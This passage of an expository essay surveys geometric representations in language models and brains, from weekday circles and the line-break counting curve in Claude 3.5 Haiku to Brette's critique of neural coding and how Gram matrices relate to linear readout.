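### Circles and helices in language models

Engels and colleagues also found their circles of weekdays and months by an automatic search. They grouped an SAE's dictionary directions by similarity and tested whether each group's activity could be broken down into simpler features. A two-dimensional feature counts as irreducible if no rotation splits it into two statistically independent parts or into parts that are never active together. A feature made up of the latitude and longitude of places would be reducible because the two are roughly independent. On a ring, knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, so the coordinates can't be independent. The groups for days, months and years of the twentieth century all ranked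 in the top 30 of 1,000 groups in GPT-2.

They also tested whether positions between the days on the circle mean anything, which Gupta and colleagues doubt. In Mistral 7B, an open model, phrases such as "very early on Monday" shifted Monday's point towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" shifted it towards Tuesday. The model can therefore place an intermediate time in roughly the right part of the circle, even though the day names alone form separate clusters.

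Numbers keep growing while their last digits repeat every ten. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that language models represent numbers on a helix, a curve that winds around an axis as it climbs. On a helix that completes one turn every ten numbers, 13 is next to 14 and directly below 23. Finding such a shape doesn't show that models calculate with it, but Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) includes a report of an addition mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B that works on circular representations of numbers.

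### Counting characters on a curve

The most detailed study of a curved representation in a language model, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), is about line breaks. Emails, court rulings and source code often have a fixed line width, so a model that predicts such text has to predict where each line ends. The study explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, does this.

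The task is harder for a language model than for a person, who can see the edge of the page. The model receives tokens, with no information about how many characters each contains. It has to count the characters since the last line break, work out the line width from earlier lines, subtract the count from the width, and compare the result with the length of the next word. In one test prompt, the lines are at most 50 characters long and the text has reached character 42. The next word would be "aluminum", which doesn't fit along with its punctuation, so the model predicts a line break.

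The researchers replaced the line breaks in ordinary prose with new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability at every width. A linear probe on the activations after an early layer explained 98.5% of the variation in the character count. From that result alone, one would probably conclude that the model stores the count along a single direction.

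To check, they averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages formed a twisting curve. Six principal components captured 95% of its variance, and in the first three it resembled a helix.

Bending a count in this way has advantages over simpler arrangements. If the counts lay evenly spaced on a straight line starting at zero, with gaps large enough to survive noise, the vector for 150 would have to be 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Language models also rescale their activation vectors between layers, which removes most differences in length and leaves differences in direction. Even if the line didn't pass through zero, the directions to its points would span at most 180°, or about 1.2° for each of the 150 counts. Giving every count its own perpendicular direction would separate them perfectly, but it would require 150 dimensions, and 42 would be just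 as far from 43 as from 150. A curve that winds through six dimensions can be long enough to keep neighbouring counts distinct while all its points stay at a similar distance from the centre.

The winding has a side effect that Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. Ideally, each count's vector would be similar to those of its neighbours and perpendicular to all the rest, but this takes many dimensions. The best approximation in a few dimensions keeps the slow waves that make up this pattern of similarity and discards the fast ones. As a result, similarity falls below zero at medium distances and rises above it again further out. The vectors in Haiku show this ringing. The researchers also produced it in a simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the others.

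### How the model compares two counts

To detect the end of a line, the model has to compare the current character count with the line width. It does this with attention heads, the parts of a language model that copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for each earlier token, then copies mostly from the tokens whose keys have a large inner product with the query. The token for the previous line break represents the width of its line on a curve much like the one for the character count.

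The two curves start out only loosely aligned. The count probes and the width probes match best at equal values, with a cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of at most about 0.25. Some heads, called boundary heads, multiply the vectors by matrices that twist one curve onto the other. The best matches then have a similarity close to 1, and each count matches a width slightly larger than itself. A randomly chosen head in the same layer produces almost no alignment.

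A plain circle is enough to show why this works. Put count i at the angle iθ and width k at the angle kθ, and let the head rotate the counts by a further εθ. The inner product of the two is then

cos((k − i − ε)θ),

which peaks when exactly ε characters remain, whatever the width of the line. If each number lay on a straight line through zero, a linear operation could only rescale it, and the inner product would be proportional to i × k. This grows as either number grows and does nothing special near the end of the line.

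The output of a single boundary head is ambiguous. For example, one head produced similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters left. The model uses about three such heads with different offsets, and their summed output follows a two-dimensional curve on which the counts of remaining characters are evenly spaced.

The last step, checking whether the next word fits, is linear. In its late layers, the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. When their vectors are added, a flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary scored 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An advocate of readout could fairly point out that the curves exist to make this readout possible.

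Attention heads also build the counting curve. The output of each first-layer head lies along an almost straight line, but the sum of these outputs is curved. Five of these heads together explained 93% of the variation in the count, and eleven heads across the first two layers explained 97%.

### Interventions on the counting curve

Gurnee and colleagues first removed the subspace containing the curve from one early layer. The model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and changed little elsewhere. Removing a random subspace of the same size didn't have this effect.

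They then returned to the aluminum prompt and replaced the average vector for 42 characters with the average for another count. This swap changed whether the model predicted a line break, even though it altered only the six dimensions of the curve, at the last two tokens and in three early layers. A similar swap for the number of characters remaining also changed the prediction.

The researchers also used their account of the mechanism to design an input that would disrupt it. The string "@@" marks the start of a section in listings of code changes, where it makes sense to begin counting from somewhere other than the last line break. When they inserted it into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line, some of the counting heads attended to it as well as to the previous line break, and the model failed to predict the line break. Of the 180 two-character strings they tried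 in the same positions, most had moderate effects, and the few that severely disrupted the prediction were mainly code symbols. Strings that drew more of the heads' attention also tended to disrupt the prediction more.

These experiments show that the line breaks depend on the subspace and that the model uses points on the curve as counts. Each swap replaced one point with another, so the swaps don't show that the path between the points matters. The boundary heads are better evidence for the curve, because one twist can line up every count with a slightly larger width only if the counts are laid out in order.

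### The curve and the features

The same study also describes the count using separate features instead of the curve. A method related to SAEs found ten features for the position in the line, each active over its own range of counts. For example, one responded to roughly 35 to 55 characters and another to 45 to 65. The researchers compare these features to place cells on a track. The ranges widen as the count rises, as they do when animals' brains represent numbers. For most counts, two features are active, and blending their directions closely reproduces the curve, with slight kinks at the feature directions themselves.

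Gurnee and colleagues regard the curve and the features as two descriptions of the same object. They think the features can describe the computation accurately, but split it into so many pieces and interactions that they impose a "complexity tax" on the reader. The geometric description replaces a long table of connections between count features and width features with one twist of a curve.

But the researchers found the curve only after using features to identify the right variables. They had started with probes and interventions and made little progress, partly because they hadn't realised that the model stores the line width only at the line breaks. Fitting a curve also takes a lot of a researcher's time and works best for a quantity that someone can already name and measure. For the steps that involve the meaning of words, such as predicting "aluminum", the study relies on features alone.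 It supports geometry as the simpler description of a count but leaves open how much of a model has such a description.

### Why nearby concepts have nearby vectors

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) sets out conditions under which the shape of a representation matches the structure of a concept. It defines a feature as a set of values with a distance between each pair. For dates, the values are the days of the year, and the distance between two dates is the number of days between them, counted the shorter way around the year.

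They assume that each value has its own direction in activation space and that the direction changes continuously with the value. The directions must then form a shape with the same connections as the concept, so a cycle gives a loop and a timeline gives a curve with two ends. They also assume that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity of two directions depends only on the distance d between the values and falls as d grows. For a small d, it is approximately 1 − cd², where c is a constant. Two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity s are √(2 − 2s) apart, so the gap between their endpoints is about √(2c) × d. Adding up many small steps gives

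length along the manifold = √(2c) × length in the concept.

Distances along the curve are therefore proportional to distances in the concept. This can hold even if the curve bends so much that straight-line distances between far-apart points are misleading.

Modell and colleagues tested this on dates and colour names in one of OpenAI's text-embedding models, which turn a passage into a single vector, and on years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. For dates, the correlation between distance along the loop and distance in the calendar was 0.97. Colours fitted less well. The years were in almost perfect order along their curve, but recent years were too far apart. Measuring time by the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, raised the correlation to 0.99. On this scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is more than four times as long as the decade from 1900 to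 1910. A model trained on web text could plausibly make finer distinctions among recent years. But the researchers introduced this scale after the ordinary one had failed, so the close fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

The researchers also had to keep only a few principal components of the text embeddings, although the discarded ones often had clear structure too. With noisy data, one false shortcut between distant parts of a curve can ruin the estimate of its length, and they often had to remove such shortcuts by hand.

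### Why months form a circle

This theory connects the distances in a model to the distances in a concept, but it doesn't explain how a model learns the concept's distances from text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace them to how often words appear together. They start with word embedding models such as word2vec, older systems that give each word a single vector and learn only from pairs of words that occur near each other. The statistic that matters for words i and j is approximately

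Mᵢⱼ = log [Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ)],

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding the two words close together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate probabilities. M is positive for words that keep company more often than chance would predict. Training produces vectors whose inner products reproduce the table of M as well as the available dimensions allow.

Suppose that M depends only on the interval between two months, so that January is linked to March exactly as June is to August. Each row of the 12 × 12 table is then a shifted copy of the row before, as in De and Chaudhuri's table of neurons, and the same mathematics applies. The principal components are waves, and month j has the coordinates

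a₁cos(2πj/12), a₁sin(2πj/12), a₂cos(4πj/12), a₂sin(4πj/12), …

The first two coordinates trace a circle once a year. The next two trace one twice a year, and together with the faster waves they add ripples to the first circle. In real text, the association between months fades roughly exponentially with the time between them. The amplitude aₙ is then proportional to 1/√(1 + σ²π²n²), where σ measures how slowly the association fades, in half-years. The slowest wave is the strongest, so a two-dimensional picture shows a circle and a three-dimensional one shows ripples.

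Karkada and colleagues compared these formulas with word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and with the activations of a large language model, and found that they matched both well. For historical years, which don't form a cycle, a similar calculation correctly predicts a rippled curve with two ends. The theory also explains why linear probes can recover dates and locations, a result the readout camp often cites. A weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, so a linear probe can recover the year from the coordinates, and it gets more precise as it uses more waves.

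They then removed from the Wikipedia statistics every co-occurrence of one month with another. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, still put the months in order around a circle. (They left out "May", which has another meaning.) The missing information came from other words. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" appears more often near "August". A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order of the months, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not restore it. The circle therefore reflects how the seasons affect the whole vocabulary, and deleting 144 entries from a huge table hardly changes it.

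Other symmetries lead to other shapes. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof from cycles to symmetry groups in general and uses it to explain why language models represent celestial objects on a sphere.

### Does the shape only mirror the data?

The success of this explanation gives sceptics an argument. Word2vec arranges the months in a circle even though it doesn't answer questions or do calendar arithmetic. Any system that fits the same statistics with inner products will also arrange them in a circle. The circle may therefore be a by-product of the training text and irrelevant to the model's computations.

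GPT-2 seems to bear this out. Engels and colleagues found circles of days and months in it and then gave three models problems such as "Two days from Monday is". They counted the correct answers:

| Model | Weekdays (out of 49) | Months (out of 144) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected from random guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has the circles but does no better than guessing at the calculations, so finding a circle in a model is poor evidence that the model can calculate with it. Ripples are also weak evidence of purpose, because they appear whenever a smooth pattern of similarities has to fit into a few dimensions.

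Defenders of geometry mostly accept that the shapes come from the data. For Goodfire, this is geometry's main appeal, because text comes from a structured world and a network trained to predict the text has recovered some of that structure. The company's essay gives an example from simulated physics, in which a model learned to predict images of a car rolling in a valley and its activation vectors formed a string ordered by the car's position. Karkada and colleagues add that the shapes are important because a network can use them whatever their origin. In Llama and Mistral, for example, changing the position on the weekday circle changes the answer.

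The line-break study is harder for a sceptic to explain, because the character count isn't a word with neighbours in the training text. The model has to compute it on every line, and Gurnee and colleagues identified the heads that assemble the curve and those that twist it. Context can also reshape a representation as the model runs. Karkada and colleagues found that when a prompt makes it clear that "May" is a month, the representation of the months becomes more circular from layer to layer.

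In mice, the head-direction ring persists during REM sleep, when the head isn't turning and the activity can't be tracking its movement. The standard explanation is a ring attractor, a network in which the connections among the cells keep the activity on the ring. On this account, a cell's place on the ring explains its tuning curve.

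## The case against calling neural activity a code

The cells that set the heart's rhythm produce electrical spikes, as neurons do, and fire faster when a person runs faster. A researcher could fit a linear readout to their activity and estimate running speed. Few people would conclude that the heart encodes running speed, yet neuroscientists routinely say that a neuron encodes a stimulus because its firing varies with that stimulus.

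In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, Romain Brette (2018) argues that neural coding can't provide a valid basis for theories of brain function. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with 27 commentaries, and Brette replied to them in *Neural coding* (2019). In their commentary, Schultz and Gava dismiss the heart example because a reasonable analysis of heart cells wouldn't pick running speed as the variable. Brette answers that they haven't explained what makes an analysis reasonable, and that the same question arises for the brain.

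### Three conditions on a code

*Codes, Functions, and Causes* (Barack and Jaegle, 2019) lists correspondence, representation and causality as the properties of a code in Brette's analysis. A telegraph message has all three. Its dots and dashes correspond to letters, they represent those letters to the receiving operator, who has a copy of the code book, and what the operator does next depends on the message.

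In a brain, correspondence means that activity varies reliably with the stimulus. Representation means that the activity stands for the stimulus to the animal, not only to the person recording it. Causality means that encoding followed by decoding describes how the activity produces behaviour. Brette accepts that neural codes meet the first condition but denies that they meet the other two.

A decoding experiment measures correspondence, so the decoder's dictum assumes more than the experiment shows. Brette thinks the wording makes this extra assumption easy to miss. "This neuron encodes orientation" can be a literal report of a correlation. Adding that the brain "reads" or "decodes" the neuron's activity turns the report into a theory of how the brain works, which the correlation alone is not enough to support.

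### The experimenter's code book

An experimenter who shows a monkey tilted bars knows the tilt on every trial, so she can make a table of tilts and spike counts, but the monkey's visual cortex has only the spikes. The brain could learn the same table only if it had another way to find out the tilts, and then it wouldn't need the spikes. Brette concludes that neural codes carry information only by reference to things whose meaning someone already knows. In his view, a perceptual system has to build its knowledge from relations between its sensory signals and its own actions.

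Mirski and Bickhard, commentators whom Brette quotes with approval, state the problem as a regress. An encoding needs an interpreter that already knows about the code, the thing it stands for and the relation between them. But that knowledge is what a theory of the mind is supposed to explain. If the theory explains that knowledge by another encoding, the new encoding needs another interpreter.

Many sensory neurons adapt to a constant stimulus by firing less. Suppose a loud sound makes a neuron fire 40 times a second at first and 20 times a second a little later, while a quiet sound makes it fire 20 times a second from the start. The next neuron then receives the same 20 spikes a second from the quiet sound as from a loud one that has lasted a while. Neuroscientists often say that adaptation lets neurons transmit more information, which is true for an observer who knows how the code has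 changed. Brette argues that anyone who makes this claim has to show that later stages compensate precisely for the change, without independent access to the sound. Some circuits may turn out to do this.

De-Wit and colleagues accept part of the criticism and propose asking what the brain, rather than the experimenter, could decode. Brette replies that a decoder, in the literal sense, turns a signal back into the original message. A neuron turns spikes into more spikes, or into a muscle contraction if it is a motor neuron, but it doesn't recover the original message, such as the tilt of a bar.

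Advocates of readout don't need literal decoding, however. Learning can adjust synapses until the right activity leads to the right movement, without any part of the brain consulting a table. Advocates can still claim that a later neuron's firing depends on the tilt because of how its inputs are arranged. This is weaker than saying that the neuron receives a message about the tilt, but it is enough to argue that some formats are easier for neurons to use than others.

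### When the same spikes mean different things

The experimenter's table also depends on the conditions of the experiment. Suppose a neuron in the visual cortex fires 30 spikes for a vertical bar and 15 for a bar tilted by 20°. If halving the contrast halves its response, a vertical bar at half contrast also evokes 15 spikes, so "15 spikes means 20°" is true only at full contrast. The experimenter held the contrast fixed and knows its value, but the spike count doesn't carry this information.

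A second neuron can solve this particular problem. Let it prefer a 20° tilt and otherwise behave in the same way:

| Stimulus | First neuron | Second neuron |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vertical, full contrast | 30 | 15 |
| Tilted 20°, full contrast | 15 | 30 |
| Vertical, half contrast | 15 | 7.5 |

The ratio of the two counts is 2 to 1 for a vertical bar at either contrast. With more neurons, a decoder can account for more conditions, such as the size and colour of the bar. The objection is therefore much stronger against single tuning curves than against decoders fitted to whole populations and tested under varied conditions.

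The animal's task is harder to account for. Neurons in V1 change their tuning with the task, becoming sensitive to the features that matter for it. Gilbert and Li, who reviewed these effects, proposed that higher areas set which calculation the V1 neurons perform and then interpret the returning signal accordingly. Brette asks what happens when one neuron receives feedback from several higher areas. If the feedback conflicts, either the areas must influence one another directly, in which case the brain isn't a chain of command, or a still higher area must coordinate them.

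### A code in the wrong cells

Brette's most detailed example comes from hearing. A high-pitched sound from the left is louder in the left ear than in the right, because the head blocks some of it. Humans and many other mammals use this difference to locate such sounds. Researchers therefore expected to find neurons that compute the difference, and they found cells in the brainstem's lateral superior olive whose firing rate rose or fell steadily with it. For decades the accepted account was that these cells encode the difference by subtracting one ear's signal from the other's.

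The cells also responded to differences in the sound's time of arrival, to its overall level and to its mix of frequencies, which didn't fit the standard model. In 2018, Franken and colleagues found that the well-studied responses came from interneurons. Experimenters had missed the principal cells, which send the structure's output to other areas, because these cells fire only briefly when a sound comes from one side. Brette calls the standard model a fiction that the idea of a neural code helped to sustain.

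The correlation between firing rate and loudness was real, so this is a good example of how neural activity can correspond to a stimulus without having the causal role the correlation suggests. It is weaker evidence against codes in general. Advocates of readout who insist on recording the neurons that project to the next area would have rejected the old account once they knew which cells had been recorded. The principal cells' brief bursts may also still carry information about loudness in some other form.

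### Loops, forms and parking spaces

Brette (2015), in *Philosophy of the Spike*, had already applied the causal condition to the older dispute over whether the brain uses the rate of spikes or their exact timing. Researchers usually tried to settle it by checking which of the two varies with the stimulus, but Brette asked which has a causal role in neural activity. Neurons react to individual spikes, whereas a firing rate is an average the researcher calculates over some period.

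In his reply to the commentaries, Brette calls the theory behind neural coding a "bureaucratic model of the brain". One official looks at an image, fills in a form headed "orientation" and passes it on. The next official reads that form, applies some rules and fills in another. Reading a form doesn't change it, and a form can wait on a desk for any length of time. The officials can't leave a form blank, so it's unclear what the one in charge of sound location should write when there are two sounds, or only wind.

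In the stretch reflex, stretching a muscle makes a sensory neuron fire and excite a motor neuron. The motor neuron makes the muscle contract, which reduces the stretch and so reduces the firing. In a coding account, the sensory neuron encodes the muscle's length and the motor neuron subtracts it from a target. Brette thinks it is enough to model the neurons and the muscle together and show that they settle into a stable state. The model needs no code for stretch and no neuron that performs a subtraction.

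For more complicated behaviour, people often infer the codes from the calculation the animal appears to be doing. Gallistel, who defends coding, gives the example of animals that steer by the sun. An animal that wants to fly due east, at 90°, when the sun is at 150° must keep the sun 60° to its right. Gallistel concludes that its brain subtracts one angle from the other, and therefore encodes both.

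On his blog, Brette spells out what such a claim requires. Let v be the values that go into a step of the calculation, f the step, e(v) the activity that encodes v, and D the change that the brain's own dynamics produce in that activity. The brain carries out the step only if

D(e(v)) = e(f(v)).

In the example, the circuit has to turn the activity for the pair 90° and 150° into the activity for a difference of 60°. Finding neurons that correlate with each of the three angles doesn't establish that it does, and the fact that the animal reaches its destination is even weaker evidence. That fact shows that the animal behaves as if it subtracted angles, but many different circuits could produce the same behavior.

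Jones and Kording, two other commentators, recommend supplementing correlations with interventions, but Brette argues that interventions may not settle such questions either. His example is a parking lot with ten spaces for twelve employees. The boss arrives early and always finds a space, while employees who arrive late often don't. An intervention confirms the pattern, since any one employee who decides to come earlier will find a space. The boss infers that everyone should get up earlier, but if all twelve do so, two of them will still have nowhere to park.

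Changing one part while everything else stays the same can therefore give a correct result but a misleading picture of the system. Brette proposes building a model of the whole system that fits all the measurements. Interventions are still useful for testing such a model, and one that moved all twelve arrival times together would have revealed the boss's mistake.

### Do parts of the brain have functions?

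Barack and Jaegle defend coding only on the question of causality. They attribute to Brette the view that an organism as a whole can have functions but its components can't, and they object that biologists routinely assign functions to parts. The heart circulates blood and the kidneys clean it, even if the goal they serve is the animal's. Researchers can also study encodings of variables that matter to the animal's survival, so research on coding can take the animal's goals into account.

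Barack and Jaegle also defend the method of explaining an ability by dividing it into simpler ones. Recognising a friend might divide into finding the face, comparing it with remembered faces and choosing the best match. Each of these tasks takes less intelligence than the original, and further divisions eventually reach operations that need none. This could stop the regress of interpreters, since each one has to understand less than the one before. Encoding and decoding suit the method because information theory defines them purely in terms of probabilities. Barack and Jaegle admit that these definitions leave the content of the messages undetermined, so it remains open whether neural activity meets the condition of representation.

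As for loops, Barack and Jaegle argue that one-way relations between pairs of elements can add up to a circular system. A model can calculate how A affects B, then how B affects A, and repeat both steps many times. Mathematicians have proved that recurrent networks, which work this way, can approximate a wide range of dynamical systems. Engineers have used models with discrete time steps to generate handwriting and speech and to control robots. Barack and Jaegle accuse Brette of confusing the linear structure of a concept with the causal structure of the system that implements it.

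Brette answers with the example of three gears, each touching the other two. Any two could turn without the third, but all three together are stuck, because touching gears must turn in opposite directions. If the first turns clockwise, the second must turn anticlockwise, and the third would have to do both. Gears in a plane can turn only if one can colour them with two colours so that no two touching gears match. This depends on the whole arrangement, so studying one pair at a time won't reveal it.

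The example partly supports both sides. The explanation needs the arrangement of the gears, as Brette maintains, but it also needs the pairwise rule that touching gears turn in opposite directions. Simulating the gears by applying this rule to every pair would show that they are stuck. Barack and Jaegle are right that taking a system apart is legitimate, as long as the researcher puts the parts back together. Much work on neural coding relates a stimulus to some neurons but stops before that last step. Brette adds that this relation isn't the kind of pairwise link Barack and Jaegle mean, because nobody says that one neuron encodes another.

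He also accepts that coding is sometimes a fair description. The eye has to turn light into electrical signals, which travel mostly in one direction through the bottleneck of the optic nerve. Questions about noise and redundancy make sense there, but he doubts they do for a category such as "tree", which may not already exist in the world as information for the eye to transmit.

### Representation without a code

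Brette's critics disagreed about whether he was rejecting representation. Huetz and colleagues, Gauthier and colleagues, and Birch thought he was, while Keijzer, Aranyosi and Harnad regretted that he hadn't. Brette thinks both groups mistakenly equated representations with encodings.

He keeps the idea of representation because some behaviour seems to require it. An animal could locate a continuous sound using only a feedback loop, by turning its head until both ears heard the sound equally loudly. But a cat can look toward the source of a click that lasts only a ten-thousandth of a second. The sound has ended by the time the cat moves its eyes, so it can't provide feedback. The cat is acting on an abstract property, the position of the source, which it has somehow derived from the earlier signals.

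Brette takes this as evidence about the cat's behaviour, not as evidence that a firing rate somewhere in its brain stands for the position. He prefers to think of representation as a process, and supports this with a scene from the TV series *Bewitched*, in which a witch freezes everyone around her. Their brains stay in one state until she unfreezes them. If a percept were a state of the brain, they would experience the same percept throughout, but in the series they notice nothing. Brette concludes that perceiving is an activity, so a frozen brain can't do it. The argument depends on this intuition, and someone who doesn't share it could say that the frozen people had an experience but formed no memory of it.

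Several commentators proposed versions of the process view. Cisek describes "pragmatic representations", activity that mediates an animal's interaction with the world instead of describing it. Mirski and Bickhard, who reject encoding altogether as an account of representation, emphasise anticipation. In their account, the brain prepares for some interactions rather than others, and this preparation can turn out to be wrong. In a children's book that Brette cites, each animal perceives a potty in terms of what it could do with it: a frog takes it for a bathtub, a dog for a bowl and a mouse for a slide.

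Baltieri and Buckley (2019) make a similar proposal for generative models, which many theorists use to describe how a brain predicts its sensory input. They suggest that such models should describe the links between sensing and acting that matter for behaviour, and need not represent the world accurately. Brette objects that one popular theory of this kind, the free energy principle, still relies on abstract variables that the brain would have to encode. Santoro, Hill and colleagues (2019) extended the debate to artificial systems in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for building AI?*

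Brette concedes that the process view raises more questions than it answers. Researchers can measure accuracy in decoding and distances in geometry, but the process view offers no comparable measurement for a new recording. This makes it harder to test but doesn't weaken the criticism of codes.

Brette's later article *Brains as computers* extends the criticism to the comparison of the brain with a computer. A computer is a machine that someone can program. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield could call the brain a computer in the literal sense because he believed that a separate mind programs it. Brette argues that people who reject this belief have to say who or what does the programming, and that "evolution" and "the brain itself" are both metaphorical answers. He has also written about *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism that he calls a "swimming neuron". Its electrical activity and movement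 belong to the same cell, which makes it convenient for studying the whole loop.

### Consequences for readout and geometry

The argument applies directly to decoding. Making a decoder more accurate or simpler doesn't turn correspondence into representation, because the experimenter still supplies the labels. Restricting the decoder to the inputs a real neuron receives brings it closer to meeting the causal condition, but doesn't show that the neuron uses those inputs as the decoder does.

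Brette also rejects a code based on geometry, which seems safer because a researcher can calculate the distances between activation vectors without labelling them. Lehky and Sereno made the case for geometry in their commentary, where they agreed that tuning curves are extrinsic, meaning they refer to something outside the brain, and proposed an intrinsic code made up of the relations among population responses. Brette says the responses "do not represent the relation, they only instantiate it", and that it is the observer who notices the relation.

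Head direction illustrates this reply. An animal cannot face 0° and 120° at once, so its brain is never in both states at the same time. A researcher finds the distance between the two activation vectors by comparing recordings from different moments. On this view, the brain need not represent that distance, just as three stones on a beach can form a triangle without representing one.

But a relation can have effects even if nobody notices it. Suppose a later neuron has learned to respond to the activation vector x by adjusting its synaptic weights to match x. Its total input from another vector y is then x · y, which is the entry for that pair in the Gram matrix. If the two vectors are similar, the neuron will respond to both, and the animal will tend to treat the two situations alike. x doesn't need to be present when y occurs, because the synaptic weights already match it. Experiments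 would have to show whether a real neuron has such weights.

We can also defend the head-direction ring without appealing to a later neuron. If the cells form a ring attractor, the ring describes how the system behaves over time, which is the kind of explanation Brette asks for. If an experimenter obtains a ring only by averaging the responses to each direction and plotting the averages, it lacks such a defence until someone shows what keeps the activity on the ring or what depends on the activity's position.

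## How far geometry and linear readout determine each other

The Gram matrix gives the responses of a neuron whose weights match one activation vector. It also determines what a linear readout learns from many examples, provided that training penalises large weights. Since the same matrix determines every distance and angle among the activation vectors, readout and geometry are in this case two descriptions of the same thing. Without the penalty, representations with different geometries can support the same linear readouts.

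### What the Gram matrix settles

Suppose a researcher has M activation vectors, subtracts their average from each, and stacks them as the rows of a table X. A list y gives the value the readout should return for each input, such as 1 for Monday and 0 for the other days. Ridge regression, a standard way to fit a linear readout, chooses the weights w that minimise

‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖².

The first term is the error and the second is a penalty on large weights, with λ setting its strength. The best weights are w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where I is the identity matrix. A standard identity turns this into w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y. Since XXᵀ is the Gram matrix K, the readout's predictions on its training inputs are

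Xw = K(K + λI)⁻¹y.

The activation vectors appear in the formula only through their inner products. The prediction for a new input uses K and that input's inner products with the training inputs. Two populations with the same inner products therefore support the same readouts, even if no neuron in one resembles any neuron in the other.

On the ring of weekdays, K² equals 3.5K, so the formula simplifies to K/(3.5 + λ) times y. With λ = 0.5 and the constant term left out, the Monday readout is a quarter of Monday's row of the Gram matrix, which gives 0.25 for Monday, 0.16 for Tuesday and Sunday, and −0.23 for Thursday and Friday.

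We can also run the calculation backwards. If S stands for K(K + λI)⁻¹, then

K = λS(I − S)⁻¹.

A researcher who fits one ridge readout per input and keeps the scores instead of the yes/no labels can recover the whole Gram matrix, and therefore the shape. But small errors in the scores can become large errors in the shape. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, prove that two populations with nearly the same shape have nearly the same readouts on average. The reverse holds only if the activity is concentrated in a few dimensions. They also show that several standard measures of similarity between representations equal the average agreement between the best linear readouts of the two, with a different penalty for each measure.

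Distances also follow from K, because the squared distance between inputs i and j is Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ. *Population codes enable learning from few examples by shaping inductive bias* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2022) uses both facts to study how a neuron learns from the neurons that feed it. The model neuron adjusts each synapse in proportion to that synapse's input and to the neuron's current error. The paper proves that what the neuron learns depends on the population only through the inner products.

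They illustrated this with recordings of about 20,000 neurons in the visual cortex of a mouse looking at striped patterns. They rotated the activity in activation space, so that each new "neuron" was a mixture of all the old ones. The tuning curves changed completely, but the Gram matrix didn't, and readouts of the two populations learned the same functions from the same examples. However, the real neurons had lower total activity than other populations with the same Gram matrix, so evolution or learning may have favoured them because they use less energy.

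### Learning from few examples

In a simulation, Bordelon and colleagues compared a population with broad, smooth tuning curves to one whose tuning curves changed rapidly with the stimulus. A readout of the smooth population learned a slowly varying target almost perfectly from 12 examples, while a readout of the other population did badly. For a rapidly varying target, the results were reversed. With 120 examples, both readouts learned both targets, so a researcher who tested decoding only with many examples would have called the populations equivalent.

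The difference comes from the principal components of the activity. Ridge regression multiplies the part of the target that lies along a component by κ/(κ + λ), where κ measures the component's variance. This leaves the parts along high-variance components almost unchanged and nearly removes those along low-variance components. A readout therefore learns quickly if most of its target lies along the first few components.

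In the mouse recordings, the leading components varied slowly with the angle of the stripes, so a readout learned to split the angles into a few wide ranges more easily than into many narrow ones. Telling bird pictures from mouse pictures was much harder, because that target was spread roughly evenly over all the components. In principle, a linear readout might still have learned it with enough examples.

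### Stretching the activation space

Now suppose there is no penalty on large weights. If we multiply every activation vector h by an invertible matrix A and replace each weight vector w with (A⁻¹)ᵀw, the new score is wᵀA⁻¹Ah, which equals wᵀh. Every linear readout therefore gives the same scores as before, even if the distances between activation vectors change.

Stretching the weekday ring tenfold horizontally turns it into a long ellipse. The distance from Wednesday to Tuesday grows from 0.87 to 8.5, while the distance from Wednesday to Saturday stays at 1.95, so Saturday becomes Wednesday's nearest neighbour. Each day is still linearly separable from the other six, and no test of unpenalised linear decoding could detect the change.

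A ridge readout would reveal the stretch. With λ = 3.5, the penalty halves the signal in both directions of the original ring. After the stretch, the readout keeps 99% of the horizontal signal but still only half of the vertical signal. Distances therefore affect how large a readout's weights must be to extract a property, as well as how many examples it needs.

Unpenalised decoding can become uninformative when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. If the activation vectors for those inputs are linearly independent, a linear readout can fit any labels, including random ones. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) cites a result by Kornblith and colleagues that, in this case, a measure unaffected by any invertible linear map can't distinguish one representation from another.

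An advocate of readout could reply that a real readout's weights are always constrained. Harvey and colleagues interpret the ridge penalty as the resources needed to build and maintain strong synapses, and a second possible penalty, on the readout's output, as the energy used in firing. If real neurons face such limits, distances affect how well they can read out information. But the penalty may differ between synapses, in which case a different set of distances would be relevant.

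### Four stimuli and sixteen labellings

A small example shows the difference between which properties a readout can extract and how it generalizes to new cases. Suppose the activation vectors for a red circle, a blue circle, a red triangle and a blue triangle lie at the corners of a square, (±1, ±1). The first coordinate is +1 for circles and −1 for triangles, and the second is +1 for red shapes and −1 for blue ones.

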